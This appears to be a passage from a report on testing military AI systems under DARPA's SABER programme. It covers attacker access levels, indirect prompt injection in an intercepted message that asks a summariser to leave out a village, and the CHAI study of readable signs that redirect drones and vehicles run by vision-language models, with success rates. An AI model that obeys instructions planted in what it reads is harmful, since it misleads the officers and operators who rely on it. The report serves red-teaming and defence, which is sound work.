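Even a good record is weak evidence when there are few cases. Suppose an army has lost 20 vehicles and knows for certain that the enemy got no weights from any of them. The chance of the enemy getting the weights from a lost vehicle could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That chance will also rise if the vehicle becomes important enough for the enemy to put more effort into attacking it.

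It is more honest to report the loss at each access level separately, then calculate the expected loss for a range of probabilities. If the probability of a white-box attacker were 20% instead of 5%, and that of a hidden-box attacker were 15 points lower, the expected loss before the announcement would be 29.5% instead of 22%. The defender needs a more exact probability only if his decision changes within the plausible range, and he then knows which probability to investigate first.

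## Language models in military systems

An enemy may be able to attack a language model without gaining a higher level of access, by putting an instruction in something the model reads. DARPA left generative models out of its exercises, so evidence on such attacks has to come from elsewhere.

### Military use in late 2026

Maven combines discriminative and generative models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), it draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. Vision models mark possible targets, and another tool suggests a weapon for each. A language model lets staff ask questions about the data in plain English.

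*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the US campaign against Iran began. A Pentagon official said Maven helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, but that figure covers the whole system and doesn't show what the language model contributed.

Maven no longer uses Anthropic's Claude, the language model that CBS News found in use at the African Lion exercise. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that Maven had moved to other suppliers "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Its users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The change followed a dispute over Anthropic's demand for limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of US citizens.

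Agents, in which a model chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, are at an earlier stage. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) mentions Agent Network, a Pentagon project to develop and test agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a demonstration run by the start-up Scout AI. After someone entered a command, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and gave tasks to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and its drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, one of which blew up a truck, all without human intervention. The company expected to need at least another year of development before deployment.

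### The four levels applied to language models

| Deployment | Access to the model | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, unchanged | White box, for anyone | Download it, compute gradients and test any text in private |
| Open-weight model, privately fine-tuned | Grey box | Use the public version as a surrogate |
| Model hosted by a company | Black box | Send text and read the answers, while the company can keep a record |
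| Model on a closed military network | Hidden box, for an outsider | Work from public information |

An Army research project shows how the case in the second row might arise. AFCEA's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities*, an article from Bastian's time at the Army Cyber Institute, describes a tool that uses fine-tuned language models to tag data for access control. If the base model is public, an enemy could use it to look for wording that makes the tool mistag a document.

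The table covers only the model. A language model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt (instructions that developers put before every request), what it can read, and what it can do. An enemy who has the weights but knows none of these three things has white-box access to the model but only grey-box access to the system. A threat model for a language model should therefore cover them as well as the seven questions for the vehicle.

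A closed network hides less than the table suggests. Press reports name the suppliers, and anyone can query the commercial versions of ChatGPT and Grok. In ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says that GenAI.mil, its central portal for AI tools, offers "real, no-kidding frontier AI algorithms". If the military versions behave like the commercial ones, an outsider can practise attacks on the commercial versions. But Vincent describes the models on GenAI.mil as "government-tuned", so an attack that works on a commercial version may fail there.

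In addition, the network is a hidden box only to outsiders. Suppose each of Maven's 100,000 accounts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being under enemy control. If the accounts are independent, there is a 63% chance that the enemy controls at least one. An insider might still find query attacks slow. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil has no API access, which would make it hard for an ordinary user to send thousands of automated queries.

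An insider could also extract information that no single document contains. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom imagines a system that can read maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment records. A user who asks which units are likely to have problems in the next 60 days could get an assessment of weaknesses that nobody has written down.

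The supplier starts with the most access, because it trained the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a US appeals court upheld, by two votes to one, one of the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. A California court had struck down the other in August. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, but the appeals court thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. That reasoning would apply to any supplier of a closed model, so a red team may want to include an attacker who controls an update.

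### Indirect prompt injection

A prompt is the input a language model responds to. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker enters a misleading instruction himself. In an indirect prompt injection, he leaves the instruction in a web page, a captured document or other material that the model will read while working for someone else.

This can work because the model receives all its input together as text: the system prompt, the user's question and the documents that the software fetches to help answer it. The developers intend the prompt and question as instructions and the documents as information, but nothing in the basic design forces the model to treat them differently. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the documents, but this only makes it less likely to follow them.

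Suppose an intelligence officer asks a language model to summarize the day's intercepted messages. The enemy, expecting interception, has sent a routine-looking message that includes an instruction for any software that reads it to leave out a certain village. If the model follows the instruction, the summary will still read well, and the officer may have no reason to ask about the village. The enemy can do this without having an account on the system, querying the model or obtaining a copy of it.

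Several things have to go right for the attack to work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the officer's side intercepts the message, a 20% chance that the software passes it to the model, a 25% chance that the model follows the instruction, and a 50% chance that the officer doesn't notice. The attack then works 1.25% of the time. If the enemy sends 100 such messages and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 72%. In practice they won't be independent, because a model that ignores an instruction once will probably ignore it again, and 100 strange messages are easier to notice than one.

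More access would still help the attacker. Queries would let him test different wordings, and seeing the system prompt would let him imitate its terms. But even without that access, he can rely on the ability of all these models to read and follow instructions, whereas a hidden-box attacker on the simple detector had to guess the signs of thousands of weights.

One defence is to control what the model reads. The Army's chatbot for recruiters draws on a curated knowledge base of approved guidance, according to MeriTalk, so an enemy would have to get text past whoever approves the guidance. This defence can't work for a tool that analyses intercepted messages, because the enemy writes them.

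### Signs that redirect drones and vehicles

Text can also reach a model through a camera. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz et al., 2025) tested whether a readable sign could redirect drones and vehicles controlled by vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. The attack depends on the model understanding the words, so it wouldn't work on an ordinary image classifier.

They used three tasks. In the first, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. In the second, a drone looked for a particular police force's patrol car, and the attacker wanted it to pick a civilian car. In the third, a driving program had to decide whether to stop, proceed or turn.

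Burbano and colleagues designed the signs in two stages. First, a separate language model proposed short phrases, received feedback on which had worked on the target, and proposed more. Then a search program tried combinations of phrases and colours, kept the most successful and generated more like them. Each sign had to work on several pictures.

Under this report's definitions, this is a grey-box attack with queries, because the attacker knows the system prompt, which is also given to the model that proposes phrases. The paper calls it a black-box attack because the attacker queries the target without knowing its weights, architecture or training data.

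The table shows how often the target gave the answer the attacker wanted on pictures that were not used to design the signs. GPT-4o is a closed model from OpenAI, and InternVL is a smaller open-weight model.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

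InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even with no sign present, so in the driving task the sign raised the rate of that answer by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think the signs worked better on GPT-4o because it reads text better. If so, better models may be easier to attack this way, but two models are too few to show a trend. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 95.5%, but the highest figure in its results tables is 92.5%.

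The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task, on the pictures used to design the sign, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof 6% of the time when the sign had optimised colours but poor wording. Good wording in plain colours raised this to about 26%, and optimising both raised it to 73%.

Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot vehicle while a second vehicle blocked its way. Without a sign, GPT-4o generated an instruction to proceed 4% of the time. This rose to 88% with a sign on the blocking vehicle and 92.5% with a sign at the side. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 17%, 54% and 42%. In one case, GPT-4o's output included a warning that the robot might crash, followed by a recommendation to proceed because of the sign. The trials without an attack didn't include a blank sign, so the comparison doesn't separate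 the effect of the words from that of an extra object. The results on wording suggest that the words caused most of the effect.

White-box access seemed to add little. When Burbano and colleagues used InternVL's gradients to adjust the text's colours and position, the attack did about as well as the black-box version. They also used full knowledge of a third model, LLaVA, to compute an ordinary adversarial patch. The patch succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and 40% when it covered 64%. These results fit the idea that access matters less for text than for pixel patterns, but the evidence is weak because a better white-box search might have succeeded more often.

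An operator who saw a picture of the sign could read it too. Burbano and colleagues give examples of signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English that also worked, so people nearby may not understand a sign that works on the model.

They argue that requiring proof of who issued a sign would be impractical on public streets, where a vehicle may have to follow directions from a stranger at roadworks. A military vehicle has a known chain of command, so its developers could more reasonably program it to ignore orders on signs. It would still need to read some signs, such as minefield warnings, and an enemy could put up false ones.

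### Transfer between models

The *CHAI* results don't show how well a hidden-box attacker would do. Burbano and colleagues designed each sign by querying the same model they attacked, and they didn't test whether a sign designed for GPT-4o would work on InternVL, or the reverse. The paper uses "transferability" to mean success on new pictures, not on other models.

SceneTAP, an earlier method used for comparison, gives a rough idea of what an attacker could do without feedback. It has a model plan the text and its position once, without revising them if they fail. On GPT-4o, it succeeded 6% of the time in the landing task and 77% in the police car task. It was given the exact picture, which a hidden-box attacker wouldn't have. Even so, the results suggest that an untested sign can work well on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

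Readable text might transfer between models better than a pixel pattern, since two models from different companies may react to different pixels but can both read English. But companies train their models differently to handle instructions from strangers, and a successful sign may depend on one model's quirks. In one of the paper's examples, a sign that had failed began to work when only its colours changed.

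A red team could measure this by designing text for each of several models and testing it on all of them. ChatGPT, Grok and Google's Gemini would be sensible choices, since all three are on GenAI.mil. Suppose a text works 80% of the time on the model it was designed for and 50% of the time on each of the other two. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read the text then has a 60% chance of success, if all three are equally likely.

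### Judging whether an attack worked

Success was easy to count in the *CHAI* tests because the model chose from a short list of answers. A summary or a plan can go wrong in many ways, so the organisers have to decide beforehand what counts as harm, such as leaving out the village. They also have to repeat each test, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Burbano and colleagues ran their driving program 11 times on each picture and took the most common answer as its normal behaviour.

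Someone then has to judge the outputs. People can do this for a few hundred, but a larger test will probably need another language model as the judge. Let *r* be the true success rate, *a* the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes, and *b* the share of successes that it misses. Then

measured success rate = *r*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *r*)*a*

With *r* = 2%, *a* = 5% and *b* = 10%, the measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. The organisers can estimate *a* and *b* by having people check a sample, then correct the result. They also need to check that the text under test doesn't influence the judge, since the judge may read the same planted instruction.

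A wrong output does harm only if somebody acts on it. Palantir, which makes Maven, says humans select and approve targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Suppose one attack corrupts 80% of summaries but officers catch 95% of the errors, while a subtler attack corrupts 20% and officers catch half. The first misleads officers 4% of the time and the second 10%, so a test that measured only the model's output would wrongly rank the first as more harmful.

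The officers in such a test should work at a realistic pace. Tom's Hardware reports claims that Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour and that about 20 people can now match a targeting cell that once needed 2,000. If 20 people split the checking of 1,000 recommendations an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each one. The Iran campaign was much slower, at about 14 targets an hour, which would leave more time for each target if the work were evenly spread.

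In a system like Scout AI's, the drones may act on the models' output before any human reads it. The models also send each other orders, so one model could pick up an instruction from a sign and pass it to the next as a command from its superior. Testers would need to record the messages between the models to find out where the instruction entered and which model should have rejected it. They should also assume that an enemy can capture a drone and study the smaller model on board, even without access to the large model that plans the mission.

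## Running and scoring a field assessment

The organisers of a field assessment have to decide how much access to give the attackers, and when. They could follow US cybersecurity testing, which alternates between cooperative and adversarial phases.

### Matching access to the test phases

In the slides, Bastian proposes AI versions of six phases from the Pentagon's 2020 guidebook on cybersecurity testing. The slides don't assign access levels to the phases, so the last column below is inferred from each phase's purpose.

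| Phase | What it would mean for the imaginary vehicle | Access that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the security requirements | Decide how much speed the vehicle may lose under attack | None needed, because the work is on paper |
| 2. Characterise the attack surfaces | List the points where an enemy could reach the sensors, data or model | Design documents, so at least grey box |
| 3. Cooperative vulnerability identification | Look for weaknesses together with the developers | White box |
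| 4. Adversarial developmental testing | Attack a prototype as an enemy would | Grey or black box |
| 5. Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | Look for weaknesses in the finished vehicle, with its operators' help | White or grey box |
| 6. Adversarial assessment | Attack the finished vehicle during a realistic mission, without help | Black or hidden box, plus any access the team gains by itself |

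A cooperative phase should find as many weaknesses as possible in the time available. If the red team spends four days of a five-day phase working out what the developers could have told it, only one day is left to look for weaknesses. An adversarial phase should show what an enemy could achieve and whether the operators would notice, so giving the team the model's weights would skip part of the test.

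People who studied the weights in phase 5 should not play the enemy in phase 6, except in a trial where the team starts with a captured vehicle. An army that expects to lose vehicles in combat should include such a trial.

According to Bastian's slides, AI security testing in March 2025 had rudimentary versions of the first three phases and nothing for the last three. One slide's claim that assessment of AI-enabled battlefield systems "does not exist" is too broad, because the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect three months earlier, provides procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the wider operational testing policy that the manual implements. Bastian's narrower complaint, that the Pentagon had no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, may still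 be right, because rules for testing a system don't necessarily cover the people who attack it.

The Department of Defense has also added guidance for the earlier phases. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* came out in February 2025, and another guidebook, on autonomous systems, followed that September (Department of Defense, 2025). The cybersecurity model itself may be changing, since the Pentagon issued a new manual on developmental cyber testing in early 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*).

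The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) has testers check a system against threats that red teams have already found, and relies on cyber defences to deny attackers data and queries. This is a good reason to let the red team try to gain access in phase 6. Otherwise, the assessment assumes, without testing, that those defences work.

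### SABER's teams and exercises

The SABER programme plans to test all of this in the field. Bastian's solicitation divides the participants into three groups:

- **Research companies** develop attack tools, and one of them combines the tools into a single toolkit.
- **Blue teams** bring their existing vehicles and drones and support the experiments.
- **A government team**, which may include national laboratories and government-funded research centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effect.

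The government team therefore helps judge its own work. DARPA told bidders that the programme's score applies to the whole red team, made up of the companies and the government team. A separate group of scorers, working from rules written before the first run, would make the results more credible.

There are two nine-month exercises. Each has four experiments, in months 1, 3, 6 and 9, and every experiment lasts at least seven days. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. It uses the companies' new tools in the other three.

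| | Ground vehicle exercise | Drone exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Blue team's aim | Drive to a goal at the highest average speed | Complete reconnaissance or strike missions without direct human control |
| Red team's aim | Reduce the average speed | Make more missions fail |
| Expected sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar and radar | Optical, possibly thermal |
| Light | Surroundings and the vehicle's own lights | Surroundings only |
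| Movement | Mostly along predictable paths | In three dimensions, from any direction |
| Location for planning purposes | Seattle | West Point, New York |

Ground vehicles follow predictable paths, so attackers can put a board where one is likely to pass. A drone may approach the same board from any side or never have it in view.

Both exercises include the software and data stores that developers use to retrain the model. One bidder asked whether the blue team would be guaranteed to train on any data the red team poisoned. DARPA gave no guarantee but said it would test poisoned data pipelines. Trials with and without a guarantee would both be useful, the first to measure how much damage poisoned data can do and the second to test whether it gets into the training set.

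In the slides, Bastian argues that attack methods developed on two such different systems should also apply to new ones. Two systems are too few to establish this. Viewpoint, light, sensors and movement all differ between the exercises, so if an attack works on the ground vehicle but fails on the drone, testers can't tell which difference was responsible. Testing the same drone with and without its thermal camera would at least isolate the effect of that sensor.

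### Contracts, dates and results

DARPA told bidders to plan for a start in November 2025, but the known contracts date from 2026. Three companies have them:

- **BAE Systems** received $3,888,370 under Bastian's programme, in a contract dated 1 February. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) describes the work as developing tools to assess ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years.
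- **Lockheed Martin** received a contract worth up to $4,699,075, also in February. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), an entry in a database of government contracts, estimates that it pays for 11 full-time staff on average. The work is at the company's Advanced Technology Laboratories in New Jersey, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).
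- **Kitware**, a software company, announced a two-year contract for $4 million on 4 May. Kitware (2026) leads work on physical-world attacks and has a partner, Scientific Systems Company, with experience in autonomous systems.

Together, these come to about $12.6 million. DARPA planned a single contract for combining the tools, but none of the announcements names the company that holds it, so there may be a fourth.

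The planned programme lasts 24 months, with the ground exercise in months 5 to 13 and the drone exercise in months 14 to 22. If February 2026 was month 1, the four ground experiments fall in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone experiments run from March to November 2027. These dates are calculated from the plan, and DARPA may have moved them to allow for Kitware's later announcement.

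No results from the experiments appear to be public as of late 2026, but that is little indication of how they went. DARPA has to approve any publication in advance, and everyone who takes part in the exercises needs a security clearance. A successful experiment would also produce a list of ways to stop an American vehicle, which DARPA has good reason to keep secret.

### Giving the team access or making it earn access

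In its solicitation, DARPA gives the red team no passwords or model weights at the start, but in its later answers to bidders it promises trials at all four levels of access. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a team that starts without the weights is not a white-box team.

The red team might gain a higher level of access during an exercise, for example by breaking into a database and copying the weights. In another answer, DARPA tells bidders to gain access to the system as part of the attack, which supports this reading. The solicitation also requires a toolkit that works with little knowledge at first and uses new information as it becomes available.

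Alternatively, the organisers might vary how much information the team gets from trial to trial. DARPA told one bidder that it would provide "different amounts" of information to examine the effect of access, which is fairly clear evidence for this reading. The ban on advance access could then apply to only some trials. DARPA doesn't appear to have explained publicly how the two statements fit together.

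The choice changes what the results mean. Suppose a team with the weights reduces the imaginary vehicle's speed by 60%, and a team without them reduces it by 10%. If a team that has to steal the weights succeeds in one week out of four, its average reduction is 22.5%. The 60% figure shows how dangerous the loss of the weights would be, while the 22.5% average shows what this team can do when it starts without them.

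The levels are also hard to compare when the red team has to earn its access. A team that spends four days of a week breaking in has only three left to design an attack, so its white-box results may look weak. But the team may break in during weeks when the blue team was careless about everything, which would make the weights look more valuable than they are.

The organisers could avoid both problems by assigning access in some trials and, in others, timing how long a team without help takes to gain it. The second set would also provide some evidence about how likely an enemy is to reach each level, which is the weakest part of any estimate of expected loss.

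### Access as an experimental factor

In the design of experiments, a factor is something the organisers change on purpose to measure its effect. Access could be a factor with five settings: the four levels and a control run without any attack. According to Bastian's slides, the exercises are designed this way, but the characteristics listed there, such as light and movement, don't include access.

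Suppose the organisers want to test the imaginary vehicle on two routes, in the morning and at dusk. With five access settings, that makes 20 combinations. Five runs of each, at 20 minutes a run, take about 33 hours of driving, or nearly five hours a day for a week. The organisers also need time to set up and remove the attacks between runs, so a seven-day experiment has little room for a third route or another sensor.

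If all the black-box runs take place in the rain, the organisers can't separate the effect of the rain from the effect of the access level. They can prevent this by running all five settings on the same route within a few hours, in random order, and comparing the runs within each such group.

Random order doesn't stop the team from learning, however. Suppose a fresh team would slow the vehicle by 1 km/h at hidden-box level, 2 at black box, 3 at grey box and 4 at white box, and that every earlier session adds 0.5 km/h because the team has had more practice. The organisers would then measure these reductions in speed:

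| Level | Fresh team for each level | One team, hidden box first | One team, white box first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden box | 1.0 km/h | 1.0 km/h | 2.5 km/h |
| Black box | 2.0 km/h | 2.5 km/h | 3.0 km/h |
| Grey box | 3.0 km/h | 4.0 km/h | 3.5 km/h |
| White box | 4.0 km/h | 5.5 km/h | 4.0 km/h |
| **Apparent value of full access** | **3.0 km/h** | **4.5 km/h** | **1.5 km/h** |

The apparent value of access is 50% too high if the team starts with the hidden box and 50% too low if it starts with the white box. The last column also leaves out what the team remembers of the weights, which would lower the apparent value further.

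Using a different team for each level solves this problem but mixes the effect of access with differences in team skill. If teams differ in skill by a standard deviation of 1 km/h, the difference between two teams has a standard deviation of about 1.4 km/h even when both have the same access. Reducing that figure requires more teams, not just more runs by the same teams, and cleared specialists are expensive.

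A cheaper solution is to have different people design and deliver the attacks. Before the experiment, each team designs its attack using only the information allowed at its level. A single crew then sets up all the attacks in random order, without knowing which is which. Nobody can improve an attack between runs, so practice no longer affects the comparison. Differences in skill between the teams still do. Because a real enemy would adapt, the organisers could also set aside the last two days for teams to change their attacks, and report those results separately.

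SABER has a similar problem over a longer period. Its hypothesis is that a red team with the new tools assesses systems more effectively than one without them, and it measures progress against the baseline from month 1. By month 9, the team will have worked on the same vehicle for eight months, so some of the improvement may come from that experience and not from the tools.

The organisers could check how much of the improvement comes from practice by using the original tools again in month 9. If the old tools score 20% above the baseline and the new ones score 40% above it, practice probably explains about half of the improvement. The organisers also need runs without an attack every time, because the vehicle itself may change. The red team will share its findings with the blue team, and Bastian plans to make the terrain more difficult as the exercise goes on.

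### How ARTE scores an attack

SABER combines the damage, time and cost of an attack into a single score, AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE):

ARTE = 1 / (*θ*ₚ·*P* + *θ*ₜ·*T* + *θ*꜀·*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If an attack reduces the vehicle's speed from 18 to 9 km/h, *P* is 0.5. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of creating and delivering the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The three weights *θ* add up to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters in a particular exercise. A low *P*, *T* or *C* is good for the attacker, so a better attack has a smaller sum and a higher score.

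The table compares two invented attacks, and includes a team that does nothing at all.

| | *P* | *T* | *C* | ARTE, equal weights | ARTE, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hidden-box attack | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| No attack | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.25 |

The white-box attack slows the vehicle to 7.2 km/h, while the hidden-box attack slows it only to 14.4 km/h. If performance, time and cost have equal weights, the hidden-box attack still scores better because it is quick and cheap. If performance has 80% of the weight, the white-box attack scores much better. When time and cost share the remaining weight equally, the white-box attack takes the lead once performance has more than about 43% of the weight.

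The last row shows a more serious problem. With equal weights, a team that does nothing scores as well as the hidden-box attack and better than one that takes away 60% of the vehicle's speed. An attack beats doing nothing only if

*θ*ₚ·(1 − *P*) > *θ*ₜ·*T* + *θ*꜀·*C*

so the weighted damage has to exceed the weighted time and cost. DARPA hasn't published its weights. Whatever they are, the organisers should check that a useless attack can't get a good score just by being free.

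The scaling of time and cost can matter as much as the weights. DARPA plans to set the scaling after the baseline experiment. If the organisers double the maximum time and the maximum cost, *T* and *C* halve for both attacks. With equal weights, the white-box attack then scores 3.75 and the hidden-box attack 3.3, so the order reverses although neither attack has changed. Setting a sensible maximum will be difficult, since DARPA justified BAE's type of contract by saying there were few or no past data for estimating how much work the research would take.

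The organisers also have to decide whether an attack's score should count the time and resources needed to gain access. DARPA told bidders that the score would reflect their research costs and computing resources. But a team that gets the model's weights from the organisers saves the time an enemy would spend stealing them. If counting the theft raised the white-box attack's *T* from 0.3 to 0.8, its score would drop from 2.5 to about 1.8, with all factors weighted equally. Scores at different access levels are comparable only if they all count the time and resources needed to gain access or all leave them out.

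SABER's targets are ARTE scores 10% above the baseline in month 3 of each exercise, 20% above it in month 6 and 40% above it in month 9. A team can meet these targets without doing any more damage. Suppose the baseline attack has a *P* of 0.7, a *T* of 0.6 and a *C* of 0.5, which gives a score of 1.67 with equal weights. If the team reduces *T* to 0.3 and *C* to 0.28, the score rises to 2.34, just over 40% higher, while the vehicle drives exactly as fast as before. The red team has made progress, because an attack with a lower *T* and *C* is easier to repeat, but the higher score doesn't mean that it has found a worse weakness.

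DARPA's solicitation describes the score as a way to show the trade-offs between several workable attacks, not to pick a single best one, and Bastian's slides plot *P*, *T* and *C* on three separate axes. Publishing all three numbers alongside the score would let a commander apply his own weights. He may care most about attacks that an enemy can prepare overnight if he expects a brief raid, but if he plans to hold a valley for months, he has to worry about the slow ones too.

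### Why the inverse of ARTE is a poor measure of risk

Bastian's slides also call the inverse of the score, 1/*R* in their notation, a proxy for operational security risk. That inverse is the weighted sum of *P*, *T* and *C*, which falls when an attack does more damage or becomes faster or cheaper. It therefore gives more dangerous attacks a lower value, when a measure of risk should give them a higher one. In the example with 80% of the weight on performance, the inverse is 0.40 for the white-box attack and 0.66 for the much weaker hidden-box attack.

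Part of the confusion may come from the drone exercise, where one table in the slides gives the mission success rate as the normal measure and the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. Dividing the failure rate by the success rate would make *P* rise as the attack got stronger. If 90% of missions normally succeed, *P* is 0.67 when 60% fail under attack and 0.89 when 80% fail. The inverse would then rise with the damage, as a measure of risk should, but it would still fall when an attack became cheaper. The red team would also score lower for doing more damage, which defeats the purpose of the score.

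The solicitation's definition avoids this because it compares the same measure with and without an attack. If the drones complete 90% of their missions normally and 40% under attack, *P* is 0.44. With that definition, the inverse of ARTE works better as a rough measure of how well the system resists attack.

Even when its scale runs in the right direction, the score doesn't measure how likely an enemy is to attempt the attack or to have the access it needs, which is part of what people usually mean by risk. An attack that takes few resources but requires stolen weights may score well and still be unlikely to threaten a vehicle that no enemy has captured.

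### How much a few runs can show

Bastian's team will have only a week for each experiment, so the number of runs will limit what it can conclude. Suppose an attack fails in all of 20 independent runs. The highest true success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05

which is about 14%. This is the 95% upper bound, and an attack that works 14% of the time would be a serious threat to a fleet that makes hundreds of journeys. Getting the bound down to 5% takes 59 runs without a success. Getting it down to 1% takes 299, or about 100 hours of driving at 20 minutes a run.

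Comparing two access levels is harder still. A white-box team might stop the vehicle in 4 of 20 runs while a hidden-box team stops it in none of 20. If access made no difference, chance would still divide four stops this unevenly about 11% of the time. With five stops against none, the figure would be about 5%.

Measuring speed gives more information per run than counting stops, because every run shows how much the vehicle slowed down. If speeds in identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 km/h, as before, five or six runs with an attack and as many without give about an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 2 km/h. The drone exercise counts successful missions, so detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 70% with the same reliability takes about 60 flights with the attack and 60 without. A finer measure, such as the share of targets each drone finds, might reduce that number.

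These calculations assume independent runs, which a field experiment rarely provides. Twenty runs past the same board may be five runs on each of four days, with similar light and dust throughout each day. If half of the variation comes from differences between days, the 20 runs are equivalent to about seven independent ones. Twenty failures would then leave an upper bound of roughly 35%, not 14%. Moving the board and spreading the runs over more days would help more than adding runs on the same afternoon.

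The uncertainty carries over into ARTE. Suppose the vehicle averages 18 km/h in five normal runs and 15 km/h in five runs under attack. *P* is then 0.83, give or take about 0.065. If *T* and *C* are both 0.3 and performance has 80% of the weight, chance alone could change the score by about 10% from one experiment to the next. SABER's target for month 3 is a 10% improvement, so a team could meet or miss it by luck.

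Choosing the best of many attacks makes luck even more important. If a team tries ten useless attacks five times each, the best of them will typically appear to slow the vehicle by about 0.7 km/h. The team can remove this advantage by running the winning attack again and scoring it only on the new runs. When a bidder asked whether new kinds of attack mattered more than repeatable ones, DARPA replied that novelty was "a heavy focus" but that repeatability would matter too. With so few runs, the organisers may have to test fewer new attacks to find out whether any works reliably.
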